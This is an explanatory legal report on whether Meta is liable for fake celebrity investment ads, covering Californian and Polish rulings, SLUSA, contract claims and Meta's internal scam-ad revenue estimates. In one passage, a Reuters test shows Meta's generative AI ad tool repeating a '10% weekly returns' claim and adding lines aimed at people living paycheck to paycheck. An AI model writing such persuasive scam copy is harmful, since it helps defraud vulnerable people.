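The share of a victim's loss that a platform should bear depends partly on what it did to the ad. Defenders of immunity say a fraudster uploads a finished video and the platform treats it like any other, while supporters of publisher liability say the platform edits the ad, finds the people most likely to fall for it and charges the advertiser. Both descriptions can fit the same platform, because its software does several jobs. Since 2024, judges in California have been deciding which of those jobs make Meta lose its protection under Section 230.

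### When help becomes a material contribution

Nearly every website alters what its users upload in some way, even if it only resizes a photo. A service loses Section 230's protection only if it makes a material contribution, which means helping to create what makes the content unlawful.

Suppose the fraudster uploads the video of the cloned presenter and Meta's software alters it. Cropping the video to fit a phone screen leaves the false claim unchanged, but adding a headline that promises a guaranteed return supplies part of that claim. Most of the lawsuits concern software that does something between these two.

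Few courts will decide this question, because Meta's terms require users to sue in the federal court for the Northern District of California or in a state court in San Mateo County, according to the investors' *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (Morris Kandinov LLP, 2026). Appeals from that federal court go to the Ninth Circuit, so its view of Section 230 matters far beyond California.

### What Meta's ad tools add

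The investors' case concerns three tools. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes them in long extracts from the court's ruling. Flexible Format selects from an advertiser's images and sets the layout and where a person will see the ad. Dynamic Creative combines sets of images, videos, text and buttons into different versions for different viewers. Five images, four headlines, three blocks of text and two buttons are enough for 120 versions.

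Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to add material that the advertiser did not supply. It can rewrite the text for different audiences, change a picture's background or insert a button that opens a WhatsApp group. The investors say scammers used these tools to run at least 86 versions of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, the Bank of America strategist.

Meta's software also chooses who sees each version. Morris Kandinov LLP alleges that the software showed people ads featuring celebrities or investors of their own race or ethnicity to make the ads more appealing. The firm says Meta increasingly does the work of an advertising agency. If that is right, comparing Meta to a television station is too favorable to Meta, because the FTC has traditionally watched agencies more closely than the media companies that run their ads.

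As the investors describe them, none of the three tools clones a voice or makes a celebrity appear to speak. A fraudster can make the deepfake with other software and use Meta's tools for the text around it. Meta could then have written a false promise of profit without contributing to the false endorsement.

### Andrew Forrest and the missing records

Andrew Forrest sued Meta in California in 2022 over fake cryptocurrency ads that used his likeness. The case has gone better for him than his abandoned prosecution of the company in Australia.

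In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), Judge P. Casey Pitts of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Forrest's lawsuit. Forrest alleged that scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's systems determined how the finished ads looked. Capital Brief reported that Pitts saw a factual dispute over whether those systems were "neutral tools that anyone could use (or misuse)" or had contributed to the ads' content. Pitts also let Forrest try to prove that Meta, as well as the scammers, had misappropriated his name and likeness.

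Pitts did not find that Meta had made the ads. Section 230 is a defence that Meta has to establish, so at this early stage Forrest only had to allege facts that could defeat it.

The 2024 ruling is also an obstacle to Forrest's broader argument that Section 230 does not cover advertising. Pitts found that Meta counted as an "interactive computer service", the kind of company the law protects, when it ran its advertising business. Goldman thought this was obvious, and in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* he mocked the judge for spending 500 words on it. Forrest's better argument is still that Meta's tools changed the ads.

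To prove that Meta had helped to make the scam ads, Andrew Forrest needed records of what its tools had done, but Meta had not kept them all. It had a legal duty to preserve evidence from 2019, when Forrest's lawyers put it on notice. On 10 August 2026, Judge Pitts ruled that Meta could have kept "final-rendering data" for the ads but chose not to, according to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026). This data would purportedly show how Meta's tools had reshaped the ads. Meta said it had needed two years to find out that the data existed, which Pitts called "simply not credible".

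Pitts found that Meta was grossly negligent but did not intend to cause harm, according to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay Forrest's costs and barred it from arguing that Forrest could have proved wrongdoing only with Meta's data. He will also tell the jury to assume, for each missing record, that Meta's tools helped to create the scam ad.

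That instruction fills a gap in Forrest's evidence that could have lost him the case, but it may not be enough for him to win. Meta can still argue that a tool that brightened his photograph or moved a button added nothing unlawful. The jury would have to decide what the tools probably did to ads that nobody can now reconstruct.

B360 reported that Meta was expected to seek dismissal on immunity grounds at a hearing by the end of 2026. If Pitts refuses, Meta will probably have to wait until after a trial to appeal, because of the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *California v. Meta*.

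### Bouck and Suddeth

Richard Seeborg, the chief judge of the same district, decided two more cases on 24 March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the people suing had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings after answering ads that appeared to feature Subramanian or Kevin O'Leary, a businessman known from the television show *Shark Tank*. The shares rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in just over a week, then fell 98% to 15 cents. Joshua Bouck, a fire captain, says he lost more than $865,000. A dry cleaner from Georgia and his wife say they lost about $1.8 million, including all their retirement savings.

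Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if, as the investors alleged, its AI had generated text and images in the ads. He cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool for an ad aimed at people interested in "making 10% weekly returns", a rate that would turn $100 into about $14,200 in a year. The tool repeated the claim and added new lines, including one that invited people living "paycheck to paycheck" to start earning a steady weekly income. Seeborg treated the added lines as Meta's own creation, even though a user's request had inspired them.

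The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial advisers whom scammers had impersonated to promote another Chinese stock. They alleged that the scammers had uploaded the false material and that Meta had delivered and "optimized" the ads. In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg ruled that Section 230 blocked most of their claims because the scammers alone had chosen to invent the endorsements and Meta's distribution tools were "content neutral".

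He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions for this. In one, a mother sued a website over features that allegedly facilitated the drug sale that led to her son's death. In the other, a boy sued the dating app Grindr after men he met through it assaulted him. The Ninth Circuit held that features for connecting people and spreading their messages were not content in themselves.

*Bouck* and *Suddeth* had opposite results because the plaintiffs made different allegations about Meta's tools. The ads in both cases may have passed through the same software. Plaintiffs now have a reason to allege that Meta's AI wrote part of the ad, but they will eventually have to prove it.

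Seeborg drew a clear line, but it is a poor guide to how much loss a platform caused. If AI-written text persuaded 5% more people to answer a scam ad, while better targeting tripled the number who did, then under *Bouck* and *Suddeth* Meta could lose its protection for the text but keep it for the targeting. That follows from Section 230, under which protection depends on who provided the false content.

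*Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the advisers later abandoned their claims about the ads and now say the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp groups. Meta calls that concession "fatal". At a hearing in August, the judge signalled that the advisers' case would be hard to win, Law360 reported.

### Creator or contributor

Goldman thinks *Bouck* may mean that Section 230 never protects new material from generative AI. Section 230 would then cover an ad tool that repeated an advertiser's words but not one that improved them. Baran and colleagues at Katten think Seeborg went further than he needed to. They say he could have held that Meta's tools might have contributed materially to the ads, as Pitts did in Forrest's case, without saying that Meta created any of the language.

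The difference matters because someone who helps another person commit fraud is usually liable only if they knew about it, while the author of a false statement can sometimes be liable without knowing it was false. Baran and colleagues give the example of false advertising under the Lanham Act, which does not require intent. A business harmed by a false ad might need to show only that the platform's AI generated it.

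This concern is less pressing for victims of investment scams because deceived consumers cannot bring these claims under *Lexmark*. A financial adviser whose business suffered from a fake endorsement is more likely to benefit.

The Katten lawyers' argument that ad tools are neutral is convincing for a tool that resizes pictures, but less so for one that writes sentences, since a human copywriter who accepts work from anybody is still the author of what they write. Under *Bouck*, Meta can easily reduce its risk of liability by stopping its AI from writing promises of profit in investment ads. Honest advertisers would lose little, since they can write their own.

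### Whether a machine's review gives the company knowledge

Getting past Section 230 did not by itself make Meta liable. The *Bouck* investors also accused it of aiding and abetting fraud, and under California law they had to show that Meta knew of the particular fraud and gave it substantial assistance. Judge Seeborg accepted that general knowledge of scams on Facebook was not enough.

Seeborg instead found a basis for specific knowledge in Meta's ad review process. One ad showed Subramanian, a Bank of America employee, offering free stock tips on behalf of "AI Investment". It advertised daily returns of 30% to 40%, roughly three to four times what American shares earn in an average year. Seeborg called such ads "facially ridiculous" and held that a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent when they passed its review.

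Meta answered that its review relied heavily on software. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance of what the software had processed. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked its AI for an ad combining a celebrity, a secret chat group and enormous profits.

In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman objects that Seeborg inadvertently raised the question of when a machine "knows" something and answered it superficially. Seeborg might have meant that leaving the screening to software was wilful blindness, a deliberate effort to avoid learning the truth. Goldman thinks that would also have needed a careful explanation, because companies now use machines for a lot of screening.

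Rebecca Tushnet, another law professor, argues in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) that the ruling penalises Meta for having automated review instead of no review. She also sees a problem for the investors. To prove fraud, they normally have to show that they reasonably relied on the ad's claims, which is harder if the ad was obviously absurd.

Tushnet's point about incentives is the stronger of the two. Under this reasoning, a platform that stopped reviewing ads would have less knowledge, though it would also let in more scams and might fall short of its duties in Europe. Her point about reliance is easier to answer. A company that screens millions of ads should recognise a familiar scam sooner than a fire captain seeing it for the first time, and the investors bought shares only after fake advisers had persuaded them in WhatsApp groups.

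On this point, Seeborg treated Meta much as the Eleventh Circuit treated the magazine in *Braun*. The court held the magazine liable because the danger was apparent from the ad without any investigation. That ad concerned violent crime, so Seeborg's approach is arguably harsher on platforms than existing law is on broadcasters. His approach also resembles the ACCC's argument in Australia about what Meta knew.

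### The securities law that ended Bouck

The investors' success lasted less than three months. On 11 June 2026, Seeborg dismissed the case in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) because of the same argument that had overcome the Section 230 defense.

In 1995, Congress made it harder to bring class actions for securities fraud by requiring investors to set out more detailed allegations at the start. Lawyers responded by suing under state law, so in 1998 Congress passed the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA). It bars a large class action under state law if the claim alleges deception in connection with buying or selling a "covered security", usually one that trades on a national stock exchange, as China Liberal's shares did on Nasdaq.

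The two sides disagreed only about whether the deception was connected with buying the shares. The investors said the ads never mentioned China Liberal and only drew them into chat groups, where other people recommended the stock. But they also said they would not have joined the groups or bought the shares without the fake endorsements. Seeborg replied that SLUSA barred the case if the endorsements influenced their decision to buy, and that otherwise they had no claim against Meta.

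Goldman calls this a "switcheroo," in which people suing a platform get around Section 230 by blaming the platform's own conduct, but their new theory then fails for another reason. Meta could also argue that the March ruling deserves little weight because the court later decided it had no jurisdiction over the case.

Seeborg left the investors free to sue again under federal securities law. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* suggests that platforms whose AI generates ads could face claims under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. Goldman doubts that these investors will try. The Supreme Court does not let private investors use that rule against someone who only assisted a fraud. It also treats the person with ultimate authority over a statement as its maker, and Meta would argue that the advertiser has that authority.

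SLUSA applies to suits for damages on behalf of more than 50 people, so victims with large losses, such as the dry cleaner and his wife, could instead bring their own case under state law. Someone who lost £2,350, as Karen did, could hardly afford to do the same against Meta.

Judge William Orrick followed Seeborg on 17 July and ruled for Meta in *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*. Scammers had used WhatsApp groups to promote shares in two other companies, Ostin Technology and Jayud Global Logistics. Investors who bought the shares also alleged that Meta had helped to develop and target the ads. WilmerHale (2026), the law firm that represented Meta, reported the win.

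Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reports that investors in two related cases filed notices of appeal in August. Its description of the cases matches *Daigneau* and *Irving*. The Ninth Circuit could settle how SLUSA applies to these schemes without deciding whether Section 230 protects AI-written ads.

### Can cryptocurrency victims avoid the same bar?

Niroshini Dassanayake and two other Facebook and Instagram users sued Meta in San Francisco in September 2026. They say ads led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers told them to send money or cryptocurrency to digital wallets. When they tried to withdraw their funds, they found that the balances they had been shown were fictitious, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). Their account is much closer to what happened to Karen than the share schemes are.

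They have a good chance of avoiding SLUSA, because bitcoin and similar currencies are not listed securities. The Supreme Court case that Seeborg relied on, *Chadbourne & Parke v. Troice* (2014), also helps them. The victims in that case had bought certificates of deposit from a fraudulent bank that falsely said it had invested in listed securities. The court let these victims sue under state law because they had not themselves bought, or tried to buy, any covered security.

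The answer could change if a fake trading site pretended to sell shares in Tesla or an exchange-traded bitcoin fund, because Seeborg left open the possibility that SLUSA covers a purchase that never took place. Whether victims could bring a class action might then depend on which asset the scammer pretended to sell, although Meta's part in the fraud would be the same.

Dassanayake and the others still have to overcome Section 230. They accuse Meta of participating in the "creation, placement, and targeting" of scam ads. Placement and targeting would probably not be enough after *Suddeth*, so they need evidence that Meta's tools supplied something false. They also cannot count on other judges to follow *Bouck*. In June, a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudsters' property ads on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

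### Holding Meta to its own promises

Victims can avoid the question of who made the ad by arguing that Meta promised to deal with scams and broke that promise. Christopher Calise ordered a car engine kit through a Facebook ad and never received it. Anastasia Groschen ordered a children's activity board and got a small puzzle. They sued Meta in 2021, and a judge dismissed the case under Section 230 the following year.

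The Ninth Circuit revived the plaintiffs' contract claims against Meta. It reasoned that if Meta had promised to take appropriate action against scam ads, its duty came from that promise and not from its role as a publisher. Section 230 therefore did not block the contract claims, though it still blocked the claims for negligence and unfair competition.

Judges disagreed about whether Meta had promised anything. In April 2025, Judge Jeffrey White found that it had, according to Courthouse News' *Meta remains on the hook in false advertising suit* (2025). He relied on Meta's commitment to "take appropriate action" and on a line in its standards about removing content that defrauds people. In *Bouck* and *Suddeth*, Seeborg found no binding promise. In the passage he quoted in *Suddeth*, Meta says only that it "aim[s]" to protect users by removing deceptive content, which he considered an aspiration.

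The two judges quoted different wording, which may explain part of their disagreement. The difference also shows a weakness in claims of this kind, because Meta writes the terms and can make its promises vaguer for future users.

They also disagreed about negligence. White dismissed a claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn users, because a rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Seeborg let the negligence claim in *Bouck* proceed because he thought the contract did not cover Meta's conduct. The victims before each judge therefore kept one of the two claims, contract before White and negligence before Seeborg. The Volokh Conspiracy tentatively suggests that Seeborg misapplied the rule, since California's Supreme Court has used it even between people who have no contract. If so, a victim before a judge who read the terms as Seeborg did could lose both claims.

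Calise's case is now back before the Ninth Circuit. In July 2026, the users argued that Meta can keep scammers off Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). In August, the consumer law centre NCLC (2026) and five other groups filed a brief arguing that Meta breaks its contract when it knowingly facilitates scam ads. If the users win, a platform could owe its users a contractual duty that a television station does not owe its viewers, who have no contract with it.

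The Consumer Federation of America has sued Meta under a Washington, D.C., consumer protection law that does not require a breach of contract. The federation alleges that Meta misled residents about its part in what it calls "the global fraud economy", and seeks damages, illegal profits and a court order on their behalf (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

Meta wants the court to dismiss the case. According to Winters, it argues that its terms of service do not guarantee safety and prevent the federation from suing in Washington. If Meta wins on the second point, this dispute could also end up in California. Seeborg held in *Suddeth* that Section 230 blocked similar claims about misleading safety statements, but the Washington court does not have to follow him.

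### The Warsaw injunction

European judges are more willing to count ad targeting against a platform. Rafał Brzoska, founder of the Polish parcel company InPost, and the television presenter Omenaa Mensah sued Meta in 2024 over fake investment ads. Some ads used a deepfake of Brzoska appearing to explain how he made money, and others falsely claimed that someone had assaulted Mensah. A Warsaw court ordered Meta to stop showing ads with their likenesses while the case continued. Meta appealed, relying on the EU's hosting exemption.

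On 27 March 2026, three days after *Bouck*, the Warsaw Court of Appeal rejected Meta's claim to be a passive host. XYZ.pl's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta's advertising model* quotes the court's reasoning. The court said that Meta has access to an ad before publication, decides whether it runs, takes payment for it, and offers tools that extend its reach and find the right audience. It concluded that Meta's role was "conscious, active and directed at generating financial gain".

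XYZ obtained the court's written reasoning, but the site is not a neutral source. It discloses that Brzoska and Mensah own a fund that has invested in it, and the only lawyer it quotes represents them. He says the court decided that Meta cannot use the hosting exemption. In the passages XYZ quotes, the court is more cautious, saying that Meta's business model "cannot be without consequence" for its legal status and that the claimants had shown enough for an interim order.

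The court also set aside the injunction protecting Brzoska, as Meta wanted, because it was too broad and could have forced Meta to filter whole categories of content, including ordinary posts by businesses. It kept the order protecting Mensah, which covered clearly described false stories. Brzoska's lawyer plans to apply again with a narrower definition of the deepfakes. The main case will decide whether Meta owes Brzoska or Mensah an apology or damages.

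Meta can reasonably answer the point about access before publication by citing Article 7 of the Digital Services Act. Under that article, a platform does not lose its liability exemption merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. The Warsaw court's reasoning is therefore stronger where it relies on Meta's targeting and sales tools.

The table compares how the Californian rulings and the Warsaw court's interim reasoning treat different things a platform may do to an ad.

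| What the platform did | Northern District of California | Warsaw Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the audience | Section 230 still applies, under *Suddeth* | Counts as an active role |
| Reviewed and accepted the ad | Not enough to lose Section 230; may show knowledge if the ad is absurd, under *Bouck* | Counts as an active role |
| Combined the advertiser's own images and text | Depends on the evidence, under *Forrest* | Not addressed in the published passages |
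| Wrote false text with AI | Section 230 does not apply, under *Bouck* | Not addressed in the published passages |

If a fraudster uploads a finished deepfake and writes his own text, Meta would be protected in California but could struggle to keep the hosting exemption for the same ad in Warsaw. A higher court might, however, treat automated ad targeting as leniently as the Court of Justice treated YouTube's automatic video recommendations.

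### Russmedia and the use of a person's data

The Court of Justice avoided the question of active and passive hosts in *Russmedia*, its December 2025 ruling on the Romanian classifieds site. The site had removed the false ad within an hour of the woman's complaint, as a notice-and-takedown rule requires, but other websites had already copied it.

The court held that the site was a "controller", which in EU data protection law means an organisation that helps decide why and how personal data is used. The site qualified because it published ads for its own commercial purposes and its terms let it copy, change and distribute them. As a controller, it had a duty to check advertisers. It also had to refuse any ad containing sensitive data about someone other than the advertiser, unless the person described had explicitly consented or another legal exception applied.

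Meta also publishes ads for its own commercial purposes and decides how to distribute them, so a court could treat it as a controller on similar grounds, whether or not its AI helped write the ad. The main obstacle is that investment ads often contain no sensitive data. An invented story about a presenter being in hospital might still count as sensitive data, because it concerns her health and the Romanian ad was also false.

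Brzoska and Mensah are also pursuing Meta through Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company's European business. EU data protection law caps any fine at 4% of worldwide revenue, not the 10% that XYZ.pl reports. People who lost money would get none of the fine. They would also find *Russmedia* harder to use than the celebrities would, because the ad did not contain their personal data.

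## What platforms know about scam ads and what they earn from them

A platform that unknowingly runs a fraudster's ad is easier to excuse than one that suspects fraud and takes the money anyway. In November 2025, Reuters published figures from Meta's internal documents that bear on this distinction. Staff in Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions wrote the documents between 2021 and 2025, according to *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, the Gulf Times reprint of the story. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the same story and several later ones.

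### Meta's estimates

In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its services showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Another estimate from late 2024 put the revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year. A broader projection put revenue from scams and banned goods together at 10.1% of Meta's 2024 total, or about $16 billion.

The $16 billion includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, whose buyers may get what they paid for. The $7 billion covers only scam ads and equals about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. In November 2024, staff also estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure or a consumer brand. That is also $7 billion a year, so the two estimates may cover the same ads. Neither estimate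 has a separate figure for fake celebrity investment ads.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% projection "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found that the true share was lower, but he declined to give the figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. His objection to the projection is plausible, but it does not directly address the separate $7 billion estimate.

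The 15 billion figure counts views of scam ads, not separate ads or victims. More than three billion people use Meta's services each day, so the average is at most about five scam ads per person a day. Dividing the $7 billion by a year of these views gives $1.28 per thousand. Fraudsters paid £13 to £26 per thousand views for the fake Starmer ads that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted. British users cost more to reach than most, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that one of Meta's estimates is wrong or that the two estimates cover different ads.

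These figures also don't show how much people lost. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. But that estimate includes scams that used no paid ads, such as fake dating profiles and free listings on Facebook Marketplace. Staff had estimated that there were 22 billion attempts at these unpaid scams a day, more than the number of scam ads shown.

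Meta's internal figures are stronger evidence against Meta than the estimates Revolut paid for, because Revolut stands to gain if platforms share the cost of refunds. Meta's safety staff might have had a reason to estimate high if they wanted a bigger budget, but Meta used their figures to plan its spending.

The documents also describe how clicking on one scam ad can lead to more, because Meta's software treats the click as a sign of interest and shows that person similar ads. Karen saw the fake Martin Lewis video hours after the fake Starmer one, which fits this pattern, although nobody has established why Facebook showed her the second ad.

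### The 95% rule

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud, Reuters reported. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance for each of 1,000 advertisers. If those estimates are accurate, about 900 of the advertisers are fraudsters and 100 are honest, and the rule bans none of them.

The threshold implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. Among 20 advertisers who are each 95% likely to be fraudulent, about 19 are fraudsters and one is honest. A company that sets its threshold for a ban at 95% therefore treats one wrongful ban as about as bad as letting 19 fraudsters keep advertising. In general, a threshold of *p* means treating a wrongful ban as *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times as bad as a missed fraudster.

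If a platform had to repay victims in full, it would refuse even ads that were very probably honest. Much of the risk from doubtful ads, which under Meta's rule falls mostly on users, would then fall on honest advertisers. A platform could also pause a doubtful advertiser's ads and ask for proof of who is behind them, which would harm an honest business much less than a ban.

Meta's estimates are also some evidence against the argument that better screening would mostly hit honest ads. If scams made up 4.3% of its ads, the same as the higher-risk share of its revenue, software that caught 95% of scams and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ads would reject about four scams for every honest ad. This is only a rough estimate, because scams' share of ads could be larger or smaller than their share of revenue.

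Meta can less easily claim uncertainty about an advertiser it has already caught. In 2024, it blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some higher-spending "High Value Accounts" received over 500 strikes without being shut down.

Some impersonation scams did not break Meta's rules, according to its staff. In April 2025, they found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 worth of fraudulent cryptocurrency ads. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had removed the ads for other reasons.

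How much this evidence would help in court depends on what the law requires a platform to know. The EU's hosting exemption depends on knowledge of particular illegal content, while a fraud score of 90% describes only the advertiser. In Australia, the documents would support the ACCC's claim that Meta knew it had a continuing problem with celebrity scams, but the ads in that case ran in 2019, two years before the earliest document. The judge in *Bouck* was willing to infer knowledge from automated review alone, though only for absurd ads.

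A regulator enforcing a systemic duty would have an easier task. It could ask whether a 95% threshold was a reasonable way to reduce fraud, and it would not need to prove what Meta knew about any one ad.

### Charging suspected fraudsters more

Meta makes advertisers it suspects of running scams but has not banned pay more to win an ad auction. Its staff called these surcharges "penalty bids" and described them as central to its work against scams.

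A penalty protects viewers only if it is large enough to make the scam ad lose the auction. Suppose a bank's ad scores 2 pence, a fraudster's scores 6 pence, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Without a penalty, the fraudster wins and pays 2 pence. If Meta halves his score to 3 pence, he still wins but has to pay 4 pence to stay ahead of the bank, so Meta earns twice as much from the scam and the viewer is no safer. If Meta cuts his score to a quarter, it falls to 1.5 pence and the bank wins.

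Stone said Meta introduced the penalties to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, Meta did not profit from the policy overall, even though it earned more from some of the scam ads that still ran.

The surcharge also makes it harder for Meta to deny that it suspected an advertiser. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It charged the company more and kept selling it ads, though Meta says it later cut ties. British prosecutors testing the money laundering theory would still have to find a person who suspected that the payments came from crime, but managers who designed or approved the surcharge would be obvious candidates.

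### What enforcement cost Meta

In early 2025, Meta's managers told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take any action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to Reuters. That limit came to about $135 million over six months, less than 4% of what Meta earned in that period from scam ads with higher legal risk. The limit also included revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake.

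Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Other documents partly support him. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. A cut of that size equals about $4.6 billion of 2024 revenue, far more than the 0.15% allowance. Meta would lose less than that, because when it rejects a scam ad, another advertiser usually takes the space.

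Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers shows that it could reduce banned ads quickly. These advertisers spent about $18.4 billion in 2024 to reach people outside China, and Meta calculated that 19% of its revenue from them came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a dedicated team, and by the end of that year the share had fallen to 9%. After what one document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025, the share had risen to 16%.

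Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta had also started admitting new Chinese advertising agencies again, so the loss of the team may not explain the whole rebound. A cut of ten percentage points was worth about $1.8 billion a year at 2024 sales, a rough guide to what Meta stood to lose by keeping the share that low.

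In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of that spending came from accounts with special protections that let flagged ads stay up until a person reviewed them. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled these accounts. Another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

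### What happens when users report an ad

The finding that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid scam reports in 2023 covers only reports about fraudsters who had messaged users. CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team, tested how Meta handles reports about ads. According to its *Ad fraud on large online platforms* (2024), the team used an ordinary Facebook account between January and November 2024 to report 122 ads it considered fraudulent. Meta declined to remove 106, removed 10 and didn't respond about the other six.

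CERT Polska chose the ads itself, so its 87% rejection rate may not apply to scam ads in general. According to CERT Polska (2024), Facebook removed a post linking to the analysis soon after it appeared but later allowed the link again.

Users told the team that Meta typically closed their reports after seven days, which would usually be too late. CERT Polska cites phishing statistics in which more than half of victims enter their details within the first hour and the average campaign lasts 21 hours. Karen also filled in the form on the first day.

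When CERT Polska (2025) checked again the following March, Meta was still closing most reports without removing the ad. Meta had also blocked one fraudulent page but left reports about related ads unresolved. CERT Polska suspected that technical errors sometimes caused Meta to tell users the wrong outcome, so Meta may have removed more of the reported ads than it told users.

In a newer and larger test, consumer groups reported 893 ads in 13 countries to Meta, Google and TikTok between December 2025 and March 2026. Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports it received. Google removed 60% of the ads reported to it and TikTok removed 21%, according to BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers*. TikTok said another 37% were already gone before it could review them. Across the three companies, 27% of the ads came down because of the reports, while 52% of reports were rejected or ignored, according to BEUC's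 *Consumer groups file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google*.

Meta's 43% is about half the rate CERT Polska found, but this does not prove that Meta improved. The groups reported different ads in different countries, and Meta may take a consumer organisation's reports more seriously than an ordinary user's.

Google replied that it blocks over 99% of violating ads before they run, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*. That can be true even if Google handles reports of scam ads badly, because reporting matters only for ads that get through. A platform that blocked 99% of a million scam ads would still show 10,000 of them.

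### Fifty reports about one deepfake

A case before the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, shows how reports can fail. In September 2024, a Facebook user posted a deepfake of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário in which he appeared to say that people could earn more from a game called Plinko than from teaching or driving a bus. The link led to a different game. Although the video promoted a gambling app, it used the same false endorsement and promise of easy money as an investment scam.

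The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* describes a video post that people viewed more than 600,000 times and reported more than 50 times. One user reported the video as a scam and then appealed, but Meta prioritised neither request for human review. Someone had also paid to promote the post. Meta disabled the ad for breaking its advertising rules but left the original post up, because disabling an ad did not trigger a check of the post behind it. Meta removed the post only after the board selected the case.

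Meta's ordinary reviewers were not allowed to remove a post for impersonating a famous person to defraud people. They had to leave that to specialist teams, which could check whether the endorsement was real. The Oversight Board thought this caution probably let through large amounts of fraud to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements, and noted that real celebrities often have other ways to get a mistake corrected. It recommended that Meta give ordinary reviewers simple signs to look for, such as speech that doesn't match the speaker's lips. The board can overturn Meta's decision on a post, but its recommendations are not binding.

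When the board searched Meta's public ad library during the case, it found more than 3,900 active ads for Plinko apps. Several used similar deepfakes, including some of another footballer, Cristiano Ronaldo.

### Easier reports and earlier knowledge

Meta has promised to make it easier for EU users to report illegal content. Reporting had taken 11 to 20 clicks and will take two with the new tool, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Users will be able to choose "fraud" or "scam" from a list without having to write a legal explanation. The European Commission made these commitments binding on 30 November, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

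Easier reporting could also affect liability, because a clear enough notice can end a platform's hosting exemption. Meta will have to separate legal notices from complaints that an ad merely breaks Meta's rules, which should make it harder for Meta to argue that a user's report was not a legal notice. Even so, if a user only ticks "fraud", the report may contain too little information to end the exemption.

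### Poland asks for a fine

On 27 August 2026, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million. He cited CERT Polska's test, then almost two years old, and concerns from European consumer groups. Meta told him it did not seek to profit from fraudulent ads. According to Notes from Poland (2026), the company said it had removed 137,000 ads and 380,000 other pieces of content in Poland for fraud in the year to June 2026, mostly before anyone reported them.

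Gawkowski acted during a campaign by Rafał Brzoska, the InPost founder who is suing Meta in Warsaw. Brzoska had started a petition to fine platforms 150% of their revenue from scam ads, and almost 91,000 people had signed it.

### How likely a fine must be

Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, an amount Meta would earn from higher-risk scam ads in about 52 days. In the November 2024 document, they concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

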